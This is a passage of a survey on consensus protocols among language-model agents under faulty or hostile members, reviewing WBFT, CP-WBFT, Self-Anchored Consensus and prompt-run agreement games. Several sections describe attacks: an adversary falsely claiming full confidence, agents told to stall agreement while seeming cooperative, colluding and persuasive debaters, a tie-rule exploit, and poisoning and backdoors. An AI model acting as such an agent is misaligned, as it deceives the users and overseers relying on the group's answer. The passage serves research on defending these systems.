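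Other results vary widely. *UDA* reports that the self-bias measured in the 2025 study ranged from −38% to +90% on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, so some models underrated their own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' scores with human scores and found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family. A fixed correction, such as requiring fewer yes votes, would therefore help some networks and harm others.

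WBFT could avoid the problem by asking each follower to compare two other models' unlabeled answers in random order. That would require another exchange of messages, because followers currently see only the leader's answer and their own. This comparison would remove the advantage a model gives its own work, but a follower that cannot solve the task would still have little basis for choosing between the two answers.

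## Experiments with weak and hostile models

In WBFT and DecentLLMs, even an honest model can back a wrong answer. A hostile model does so deliberately and can also misreport its confidence. Researchers have tested several defences against hostile models, although the "malicious" models in one prominent test were only weak.

An early defence was BlockAgents, which Bei Chen and colleagues presented in 2024. As Jo and Park describe it, worker agents write answers and evaluator agents judge them. The evaluators compete to put their assessments into a valid block, and the first to succeed becomes the leader. The other evaluators then debate the leader's block in rounds until a majority accepts it. If no majority forms within a set number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader. A majority is a weaker requirement than PBFT's quorum, because two majorities may share only one evaluator,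 and that evaluator may be faulty.

Luo and colleagues report that BlockAgents kept the effect of poisoning on accuracy below 3% and the success rate of backdoor attacks below 5%. Poisoning means feeding a system corrupted material, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Luo and colleagues don't say how many agents were hostile, so little can be inferred from these figures about how many faults the design tolerates. They also describe BlockAgents as a way to protect the training of models, whereas Jo and Park describe a system that answers questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on groups of models, lists a successor by some of the same researchers, called AgentChain, which is explicitly for question answering.

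### Confidence in place of ratings

In WBFT, a model's weight depends on the leader's assessment of it. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead based the weight on a model's confidence in the answer it has just given. They called this method CP-WBFT, for "confidence probe", and tried two ways of measuring confidence.

The simpler way is to ask the model to give, with its answer, a confidence score from 0 to 1, where 0.2 means very uncertain and 1 means completely certain.

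The other way is to read the confidence from inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. Zheng and colleagues take the numbers from one middle layer, average them over the whole answer, and compress the resulting 4,096 numbers to 256. A simple classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns these into a confidence value that estimates whether the answer is correct. On questions held back for testing, it classified about 85% of the answers to arithmetic problems correctly, and 93% to 95% of the answers to safety questions.

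The method then has two stages. First, each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours (the agents it can exchange messages with) and, if a neighbour is more confident, adopts that neighbour's answer. Second, the group averages the confidence of the agents behind each remaining answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters matters only in a tie. If two agents back "42" with a confidence of 0.9 and five back "40" with 0.7, the group picks "42".

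Despite its name, CP-WBFT has none of PBFT's phases. It has no leader, prepare votes, commit votes or view changes, and nothing prevents a faulty agent from sending different answers to different neighbours. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) contrasts CP-WBFT, which returns an answer without a certificate, with its own protocol, in which 2f + 1 agents sign the outcome so that an outsider can check it later.

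### Six faulty nodes out of seven

Zheng and colleagues tested CP-WBFT on networks of seven agents. They called six of the agents Byzantine, or 85.7% of the network, which is far above the one-third limit. They used ten school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection and ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

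The experiments also varied which agents could talk to each other. In a complete network, every agent talks to every other. In a star, all messages pass through one central agent, and in a chain, each agent talks only to those directly before and after it. The other three were tree, layered and random networks. The table gives the percentage of all seven agents that held the right answer after the exchange. The results with the hidden-layer probe were the same for arithmetic and safety.

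| Network | Hidden-layer probe | Stated confidence, arithmetic | Stated confidence, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Star, stronger model at the centre | 100 | 100 | 43 |
| Random | 57 | 91 | 23 |
| Layered | 57 | 79 | 36 |
| Tree | 57 | 73 | 9 |
| Chain | 43 | 81 | 31 |
| Star, weaker model at the centre | 29 | 69 | 4 |

With the hidden-layer probe, the group picked the right answer every time, even in the star network where only two of the seven agents ended up with that answer. This is possible because the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence, so two agents with high confidence in the right answer beat five with less confidence in a wrong one.

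The percentages in that column correspond to seven, four, three or two agents out of seven, as one would expect if the stronger model's right answer reached only its direct neighbours. In a chain, for example, an agent in the middle has two neighbours, so three agents end up with its answer. A further test with 15 agents, 14 of them "Byzantine", gave 100% in the complete network and 13% (two agents out of 15) in the chain.

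The two measures of confidence are hard to compare, because Zheng and colleagues tested them with different models and questions. The tests of stated confidence used GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model and GPT-3.5 Turbo for the six others. The tests of the hidden-layer probe used Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, each with eight billion parameters. All ten safety questions for stated confidence were harmless, while a model should refuse half of those for the probe.

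Stated confidence has another problem on safety questions. Each model had to report how sure it was that it should give a helpful answer, so a model that rightly refused a dangerous request would report a number near zero and lose to any model willing to answer. The test included only harmless questions, so this problem could not appear in the results.

### Why the one-third limit still holds

The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, not hostile ones. They had the same instructions as the stronger model, which began by telling them that they were helpful assistants. In the complete network with stated confidence, 70% of the agents' answers to the arithmetic problems were right before they exchanged anything. Even if the stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, was always right, the six weaker ones must have been right at least 65% of the time.

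The one-third limit covers the worst that faulty nodes could do, so one test with well-meaning nodes can't establish it, however many of them make mistakes.

The 100% figure includes the six "Byzantine" agents, so they were cooperative enough to drop their wrong answers and adopt the right one. Hostile agents would have kept reporting wrong answers, limiting the figure to at most one in seven, or 14%.

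Agreement would also be an odd thing to measure if six of the seven nodes were truly hostile. Safety would be guaranteed, because the one honest node would have no other honest node to disagree with, but the user would still have to work out which of the seven to believe.

Zheng and colleagues also ran an earlier comparison, which they read as evidence that language models tolerate two to three times as many malicious nodes as traditional agents. The traditional agents had fixed answers, and the malicious ones were always wrong, so the group failed once most agents were malicious. The "malicious" language models were right more than half the time on arithmetic. The two groups therefore differed in both the type of agent and how often the faulty ones were wrong.

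Zheng and colleagues picked questions that separated strong models from weak ones, which explains much of the rest of their results. In the tests with the hidden-layer probe, exactly one-seventh of the initial answers were right in every network, as would happen if Llama 3.1 got every question right and all six copies of Llama 3 got every question wrong. Llama 3.1 alone would then also have scored 100%.

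The method had to recognise the one right answer among seven, a task the probe had been trained for. Ten questions are too few to measure how reliably it does so, because a method that is right 74% of the time will get all ten right about once in 20 attempts. The network also scored 100% on ten common-sense questions, although the probes were much weaker on that subject. Even the most accurate one gave a randomly picked right answer a higher value than a wrong one only about 70% of the time. At that rate, ten successes in a row would happen about 3% of the time. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chosen questions also happened to suit the probe.

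The experiment illustrates that agents face a different problem if they can check content. If the question is to find two factors of a large number, a single honest agent can send the factors and the others can multiply them to confirm the result. They can then accept the right answer no matter how many agents send wrong ones. PBFT's nodes have no such check when they decide which of two valid requests should come first, because either order would be acceptable. They can rely only on one another's votes, so the proportion of faulty nodes matters. Most questions that people ask language models fall between these two cases, since a model can often judge an answer but not with certainty.

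### One false claim of certainty

CP-WBFT relies on agents to report their confidence honestly, so a single agent that overstates its confidence can decide the network's answer. Suppose six honest agents in a complete network answer "42", each with a confidence of 0.9, and one hostile agent answers "17" and claims 1.0. In the first stage, all six honest agents see a more confident neighbour and adopt "17". Even if they had kept their answers, "17" would have won in the second stage because its average confidence is higher. Adding more honest agents with a confidence of 0.9 would not change either outcome.

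The hidden-layer probe is harder to fool only if someone trustworthy runs it. When each participant runs its own model, it also runs the probe and can report a value of 1.0 regardless of the result.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues tested the attack on a network of four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary replayed an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question, and always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

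One test used 100 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak one. In the complete network, the share of agents with the right answer fell from 52.7% to 42.3% under CP-WBFT. On 30 common-sense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one, the share fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. These averages include the adversary, which is almost always wrong, so they could not have exceeded about 86%.

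The exchange brought the honest models into agreement, which removed the disagreement that might have warned a user of errors. On MATH, the weak models' accuracy rose from 23% to 49% while the strong models' fell from 81% to 50%, which suggests that nearly all of them gave the same answer by the end. On the common-sense questions, both groups finished at 17%.

### Scoring the neighbours yourself

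Lee and colleagues propose a different method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which an agent ignores what its neighbours claim about themselves. F is the number of faulty neighbours that the designer wants each agent to withstand. Each agent starts by answering the question and scoring its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps for a set number of rounds:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
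2. It scores each neighbour's answer. The instructions tell it to solve the problem by itself first and then judge the proposed answer.
3. It looks at the neighbours that scored lower than its own answer and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and writes a new answer or keeps the old one. It then scores the result.

For example, suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its four neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If F = 2, it drops the answers scored 0.4 and 0.2. If F = 3, it also drops the one scored 0.7. It never drops the one scored 0.9, because that answer scored higher than its own.

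The scores are private, so an adversary gains nothing by claiming to be certain. Self-Anchored Consensus kept average accuracy almost unchanged in the complete network, at about 54% on MATH and 69.5% on the common-sense questions.

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and harder problems. The table below covers complete networks. The second and third columns show the percentage of all agents with the right answer before and after the exchange. The fourth shows how often the majority was right under Self-Anchored Consensus, and the last shows the strong models' accuracy in those runs before the exchange.

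| Test and strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus | Majority right | Strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 | 80 | 81 |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 83 | 83 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 | 74 | 68 |
| Five common-sense tests, Qwen3-4B | 46.7 → 34.7 | 46.9 → 48.9 | 56 | 53 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9 → 0.0 | 61.4 → 58.6 | 77 | 74 |
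| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 → 5.7 | 57.1 → 53.3 | 93 | 100 |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students. The HMMT test had three adversaries and no weak models, while each of the other tests had one adversary and two weak models.

Self-Anchored Consensus did far better than CP-WBFT on every test, so scoring by the receiver clearly works against this attack. It is less clear that the network was worth using, since its majority was no more accurate than one strong model alone with the GPT models, and a few points more accurate with the small Qwen models. The method also needs many model calls. Lee and colleagues' formula gives n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, or 91 calls per question for the seven agents and six rounds in these tests.

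Discussion lowered the score on HMMT. All four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol began with the right answer to every problem, so a majority vote without discussion would have scored 100%. After six rounds of discussion, the score was 93%. Lee and colleagues do not report such a vote for any of the tests, although it is the obvious alternative when most agents are strong.

A user who cannot tell the strong agents from the weak ones would still have a reason to use a network, because a single agent picked at random might be the adversary. But Self-Anchored Consensus leaves each agent with its own final answer and has no step that settles on one for the whole group, so Xu and Ounis do not count it as a consensus protocol in the fault-tolerance sense. Lee and colleagues counted the majority themselves when they evaluated the results. A real network would need some way to collect and count the answers, and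 an agreement protocol such as PBFT could do this.

### What a robust network guarantees

An agent that drops messages from F neighbours needs more than F neighbours, or it may have no messages left to use. Groups of agents can also cut themselves off in this way if they have too few links to the rest of the network. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. After dropping F messages, that agent still has at least one from outside its group.

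Seven agents in a complete network are 4-robust, which satisfies the condition for F = 3. If one group has three members, for instance, each of them has four neighbours outside it. A chain or a star is only 1-robust, so it meets the condition only for F = 0. In a star, if two groups each consist of one outer agent, each agent's only neighbour is the centre. Several of the networks in which Zheng and colleagues reported success would therefore not qualify.

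Lee and colleagues derive two properties from this condition. They assume that no reliable agent has more than F faulty neighbours. They count weak models as faulty along with hostile ones, so F is 3 in the main tests even though there is only one adversary.

The first property is that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns these scores itself, so the property's usefulness depends on how well the agent judges answers. If the agent scores a hostile agent's wrong solution above a reliable agent's right one, it may keep the wrong solution. The property doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep a right answer, or that it will prefer the right answer if it does.

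The property can also fail for a weak agent. Suppose such an agent scores its own answer 0.3, a hostile neighbour's answer 0.4 and every reliable neighbour's answer 0.9. No neighbour scored below 0.3, so the agent keeps every answer, including the hostile one. The filter therefore hasn't protected the agent, though the agent will probably still follow the answers it scored 0.9.

Under the second property, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, after every agent drops up to F neighbours. Lee and colleagues infer that the reliable agents remain connected to one another, but the property as they state it allows that one agent to be hostile and the remaining links to run through hostile agents. To exclude this, the network would have to stay connected even after each agent had lost F links to the filter and up to F more to faulty neighbours. By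 the paper's lemma, a (2F + 1)-robust network would do so. A complete network of seven agents is (2F + 1)-robust for F = 1 but not for F = 3.

Both properties depend on how many agents are reliable, and an agent doesn't count as reliable on a question it gets wrong. GPT-4o-mini initially got about a fifth of the MATH problems wrong. If all four copies fail on the same problem, every agent in the network is faulty, and the proofs no longer apply. This is most likely on hard questions, where a user most needs the group.

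### Attacks that aim to persuade

The attack in the retest was well suited for use against CP-WBFT but not against Self-Anchored Consensus. If an agent ignores claims of confidence, the adversary contributes only an answer to a different question, which a capable model can easily recognise as wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this one kind of hostile behaviour.

Lee and colleagues varied the number of adversaries on 30 MATH problems, replacing the weak models one by one until there were three adversaries and four strong models. In the complete network, the majority was right 83%, 87% and 93% of the time with one, two and three adversaries. They consider this consistent with the protection that a robust network should give. But CP-WBFT's accuracy also rose, from 33% to 43% and then 60%, though it lacks the robust network's filter. The likelier reason is that a second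 or third adversary of this kind does little extra damage. Results in a larger network, with six strong models, two weak ones and one adversary, resembled those of the main test.

An attacker who knew about the scoring would send a plausible solution with an error that is hard to find. An agent's defence would then depend on its own ability to solve the problem, which also limits followers in WBFT. The filter could even harm a weak agent. Models often prefer their own answer even when it is wrong, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct neighbours, drop them and keep its wrong answer.

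How easily other models are persuaded depends on the attacker. *MADBench* (2026) tested debates among five agents in which three colluded to give the same wrong answer. The colluding agents changed the final result in 28.3% of cases, but at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The paper notes that more carefully designed arguments might persuade more of them. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that one persuasive hostile agent among four cut the accuracy of a debate from 69% to 25% and remained effective against existing Byzantine defences.

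Hostile agents can also win without persuading anyone, by exploiting the rules for counting votes. Xu and Ounis found such a weakness in their own protocol, which uses a quorum, signatures and proofs. Of eight honest agents judging whether the evidence supported a claim, three thought it did and five considered it insufficient. Two hostile agents voted with the three, which tied the vote at five to five, and the published rule for ties favoured "support". The protocol was set to tolerate two faults, so five agents were enough for a quorum, and it issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view.

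The proofs were correct, because the protocol had never guaranteed that the group would follow the honest majority. Xu and Ounis fixed this with four lines of code that require the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. With this change, the group sometimes reached no decision, though in their tests this happened in at most two rounds in a hundred.

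## Experiments in which the models conduct the agreement themselves

In PBFT and WBFT, ordinary code delivers the messages, counts the votes and declares the result. WBFT's models supply only answers and votes, so they cannot skip a phase or miscount a quorum. Some researchers have tested a different design, in which each model reads the rules in a prompt (its written instructions) and the models must reach agreement through their own decisions. Unlike a program, which applies a rule the same way every time, a model may misread the rule, stop following it or wait another round.

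### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tried this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a simple task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on any one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent sends all the others a proposed number and a short explanation. The agents then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. The outcome is valid if all honest agents hold the same number at the end and one of them started with it.

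An ordinary program could solve this almost at once when no agent is hostile. After the agents exchange their starting numbers, they all have the same list, so a rule such as "take the smallest" gives everyone the same valid answer. The prompt contained no such rule. Its instructions were for each agent to look at what most of the others were proposing and to propose a number that would help the group agree.

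Without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the prompt told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another, but in 59.1% when it said the network might contain malicious agents, although it contained none. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that mentioning possible malicious agents is harmful in itself, but the reassurance in the first prompt may account for part of the difference. The second prompt also set a harder task, because the agents had to judge whether the honest ones had agreed without knowing which ones were honest.

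El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game for four models. Each model broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. Everyone gets 10 points if all four choose the stag. A model that chooses the hare always gets 3, and one that chooses the stag gets nothing if any other model chose the hare. In one version, each model saw the words of only two of the other three. All four chose the stag in every round when the prompt didn't mention this restriction, but in only 5% of rounds when it did. The prompt that omitted the restriction also omitted the number of players, so the disclosure may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the models clearly had enough information to cooperate, and the longer prompt made them less likely to do so.

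### How hostile agents stall a group

Berdoz and colleagues next added one to four hostile agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. The hostile agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit, and the honest agents rarely reached an invalid result, so the attack harmed liveness much more than validity.

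The stopping rule helps to explain this. The prompt advised hostile agents that voting to continue was usually their best move. With eight honest agents and one hostile agent, six votes to stop end the game, so two honest agents can hesitate without prolonging it. With three or four hostile agents, ending the game takes eight votes, so all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round.

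No protocol could have guaranteed a valid result in this game. Suppose nine agents propose nine different numbers, and the one hostile agent among them behaves exactly as an honest one would. Whichever number the group chooses, the hostile agent might have proposed it, which would make the result invalid. But this does not explain the timeouts. The simulation made hostile agents send the same message to everyone, so all honest agents saw the same list, and a program could have reached agreement immediately by applying any fixed rule to it.

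That restriction also makes the attack weaker than a full Byzantine fault. On the other hand, Berdoz and colleagues tested only one hostile strategy and only two small models from one family, whose success rates are poor estimates of what larger models would achieve.

### Discarding the extremes

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) compared models with what is possible according to classical theory. Their game has N agents, B of which are hostile. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round, it gives its model the numbers it received in the previous round, asks for a new number, and sends the result to its neighbours. The group succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number after a fixed number of rounds. This test is easier than the previous one because the agents don't have to vote on stopping and any shared number counts.

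The experiments used 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, again with numbers from 0 to 50. Some hostile agents tried to pull the group towards 50 and others towards 0. With 15 honest agents, N is 15 + B, so the condition N ≥ 3B + 1 holds for up to seven hostile agents. In a complete network, an algorithm can guarantee agreement throughout that range, but the models often failed with only two hostile agents.

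In a classical remedy, each agent sorts the numbers it receives, discards the B smallest and the B largest, and applies a fixed formula to the rest. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 24, 25 and 27, and two hostile ones propose 1 and 49. Discarding two numbers from each end leaves 22, 24 and 25. A hostile agent's number can remain only if it lies between two honest agents' numbers or equals one of them, because the other hostile agents are too few to fill either discarded group.

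Anand and Pappas used code to discard the extremes but let the model choose the next number from what was left. The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which the group agreed in a complete network. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words.

| Temperature | No hostile agents | Two hostile | Two hostile, filtered | Four hostile | Four hostile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
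| 0.3 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Ten runs is a small sample, and the unfiltered rates vary widely. In another test with two hostile agents, the groups agreed in 40% of runs when they had 10 rounds, 70% when they had 20 rounds, and 20% when they had 30 rounds. With six hostile agents, they never agreed, however many rounds they had. Still, the advantage of filtering is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

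The filter kept working even with more than seven hostile agents, where the theory no longer guarantees that it will. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee has to hold against the worst possible attack. Here the hostile agents proposed numbers near 0 and 50, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

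Filtering helped even when no agent was hostile. In one test, the code always discarded the six lowest and six highest numbers, and the rate of agreement among 15 honest agents rose from 60% to 100%. At most three numbers can have been left, so the models had little to disagree about and the agreement came mostly from the code. Self-Anchored Consensus, the method in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapts this kind of filter to written answers, which an agent has to score because it can't sort them by size.

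In a second network, where not every agent could reach every other, the classical algorithm is guaranteed to succeed with up to four hostile agents. The unfiltered models did well within that limit, and filtering added little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's many connections, but a complete network has even more, and the unfiltered models did badly there. Perhaps such a small model works better with a shorter list of numbers.

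### Stronger models and larger groups

More capable models do much better when no agent is hostile. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1. Each agent could talk only to its neighbours, and the prompt did not suggest a method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 69% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 67%.

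Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in the small networks but almost never with 100 agents. Grötschla and colleagues also noticed that agents generally believed what their neighbours told them. This makes cooperation easier, but it would also help a dishonest agent mislead the others.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, offer an explanation for the effect of size. Their agents choose between two options that are equally good. One agent at a time sees what all the others currently favour and then chooses again. Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. For most of the models tested, the chance that an agent chooses the first option is close to

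P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. With β = 0, an agent chooses either option with equal probability. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent chooses that option with a probability of 60% for β = 1 and 82% for β = 3.75. The results for GPT-4 Turbo fit β = 3.75.

Even when the whole group agrees, each agent still has a small chance of switching, equal to 1 − P(1), or roughly e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about Ne^(−2β) of them will be out of line at any time. Complete agreement is therefore likely only if this number is below one, which requires

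β > (ln N)/2.

That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, but β itself tends to fall as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups stop agreeing reliably at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) contains the closest test of a strong 2026 model. In its game, 36 agents have up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue, and none of them earns anything unless all 36 agree. Half of the agents earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half earn the reverse. Across six conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games (72%). Six older open models did so in 2 of 1,080 games under the same conditions. The table shows how many of the 30 games in each condition ended in agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

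| Network | Messages to neighbours allowed | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents with many connections | 30 | 28 |
| Small world, with some long-distance links | 30 | 23 |
| Nine close-knit groups of four | 18 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did well mainly because it readily gave up its preferred colour when most of its neighbours chose the other one. In tightly connected groups, this habit can prevent agreement. Once all four members of a group are red, each sees mostly red and has no reason to change, even if the next group is entirely blue. Messages helped because agents used them to describe what was happening outside their own group.

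Jones and colleagues included no hostile agents, so the 71% result doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol would handle Byzantine faults. A model that follows its neighbours so readily might do worse if an attacker controlled most of them.

### Talking until everyone agrees

In *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation*, Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues (2025) had models discuss questions that have right answers, unlike the arbitrary choice of a number or a colour. The group wants a blockchain to handle decisions such as jury verdicts, where a majority may not be enough. Each node runs a language model. The models answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a set number of turns. If they all agree within those turns, the network records the whole discussion in a block. Otherwise it records an empty block, and a different set of models may try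 the question later.

The paper offers proofs that this process is consistent and live. The consistency proof asserts what it needs to establish, that every honest model gives the same answer after enough rounds. The liveness proof relies on the fact that the network keeps producing blocks. This doesn't establish liveness in the usual sense, because empty blocks count and a network could keep producing them without ever answering a question.

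Unanimity also gives every participant a veto. Pokharel and colleagues define consensus as agreement among the honest models, but the network can't identify them, so one model that always dissents can block any decision. If a tenth of the models in a large network always dissent, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 59% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 12 has a 28% chance.

In the experiments, discussion made Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters more accurate from turn to turn, while the accuracy of Llama 2 with 13 billion levelled off or fell. The two models belong to different generations, so size may not be the only reason. *L-MAD* (2026) reports a similar pattern in legal reasoning. Models with at least 30 billion parameters generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared conclusion. Models with about 8 billion did better when they worked separately and then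 voted, because in discussion they tended to adopt the first or dominant view even if it was wrong.

It is unclear how much the discussion helps. Pokharel and colleagues report 80% accuracy on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues measured 88% for a single Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, though on a different set of GSM8K problems. Reaching unanimity took from two and a half minutes with three models and two turns to five and a half minutes with five models and three turns.

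Models may also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), agents started from the beliefs that people had brought to a group discussion of a puzzle. The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people had. Much of the gap arose because some people had not taken part in the discussion, but a substantial gap remained in groups where everyone had. Full agreement was not a reliable sign that the answer was right.

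### Leaving the decision to stop to code

Ruan and colleagues let models discuss a question but use code to decide when they have finished. In their protocol, called Aegean, a leader collects answers and reasoning from a majority of the models and sends them to everyone. Each model then writes a revised answer, and the process repeats. The code accepts an answer once at least α models give it and it has kept that support for β rounds in a row. (This β has nothing to do with the majority-following measure above.)

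Suppose three models run Aegean with α = 2 and β = 2. They first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. The majority has changed, so the count starts again. If 13 keeps its majority in the next round, Aegean returns 13. A protocol that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

On GSM8K, waiting for a second round raised accuracy from 85% (β = 1) to about 98% (β = 2). Higher values of β took longer without improving accuracy further. On olympiad mathematics with five models, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or five matching answers were required, but stricter requirements took longer.

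Aegean also comes with proofs that its answer is at least as good as the best first answer from some majority of the models, and that any later answer is no worse. Both proofs assume that a model that reads several solutions will always produce one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this assumption by showing DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the much weaker Llama 3.1. On problems from the AIME competition, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%. But DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70% of the problems, so Llama must have got at least 15% of them wrong despite seeing a correct solution. The assumption as stated is therefore false for Llama. The code can guarantee that an answer was stable, but the answer's quality still depends on whether the models recognise good reasoning.

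### When code runs the whole protocol

The failures of Qwen and Llama at choosing a number are not evidence against PBFT or a repaired version of WBFT. In PBFT, each node's software, not the model, checks whether enough commit messages have arrived, so a confused model cannot cause two honest nodes to record different results. A model that loses track of the game in a prompt-based experiment might still be an adequate voter.

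Even when code counts the votes, honest models that prefer their own answers can prevent a decision, as in the five-model example of WBFT. If the choice is arbitrary, a programmer can avoid this problem with a rule such as "take the smallest number", but no such rule will choose the right treatment for a patient.

When answers are numbers, code can sometimes produce a good result even if the models never agree. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave each agent in a group one private fact about a company's staffing needs. The agents discussed the facts for ten rounds and estimated how many workers each of three jobs would require. They knew the group's decision would be the median of their estimates for each job, but nobody asked them to agree. The models were recent versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude.

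In the harder of two tasks, some facts described the same contract twice or cancelled an earlier one. When the agents could explain their estimates, their median estimate was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, although they still disagreed at the end of 72 of those. When they could exchange only numbers, they agreed in 38 of 240 runs, but the number was wrong in 37 of those.

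## Shared errors and the assumption of independent failure

PBFT's guarantees hold as long as at most f nodes are faulty, whatever makes them fail. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes this requirement more accurately than *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which says classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that nodes fail independently. PBFT's proofs don't establish how likely it is that at most f nodes will be faulty, so independence matters when a designer chooses f. If servers rarely break, and rarely break together, one fault among four nodes is a reasonable limit.

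When models vote on the answer itself, a model that gets the question wrong counts towards f, as in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, because the others cannot tell it from an attacker. One misleading question, or one falsehood in the web pages that all the models were trained on, can therefore make most of the group answer incorrectly at once, even without an attacker.

### Four models with a common weakness

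Suppose that four models vote, a quorum is three, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong is

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037, or 0.37%.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a cause that hits all four, such as ambiguous wording. The cause affects 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each model errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The chance that three or more are wrong becomes

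0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

That is nearly 14 times as often, although no model has become less accurate. The chance of exceeding f = 1, meaning that at least two models are wrong, rises much less, from 5.2% to 6.5%. Two wrong models out of four can only prevent a decision, but three can approve a false answer.

To form a wrong quorum, the models that err must also support the same false answer. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them independently, a wrong quorum forms only about 0.04% of the time. A common cause of error tends to remove this protection, because wording that misleads the models usually leads them to the same wrong answer. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore applies quorum reasoning only after limiting how much support any one wrong answer can gather. Scattered errors protect WBFT less than they protect an ordinary vote, because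 a follower that reached a different answer can still support the leader's wrong one if it judges it at least as good as its own.

Adding models would not solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that second chance is 5% however many models vote. If the common cause raised each model's error rate only to 40%, a large group would still have a correct majority, but the 60% of models that were correct would fall short of a two-thirds quorum.

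### Programs written separately

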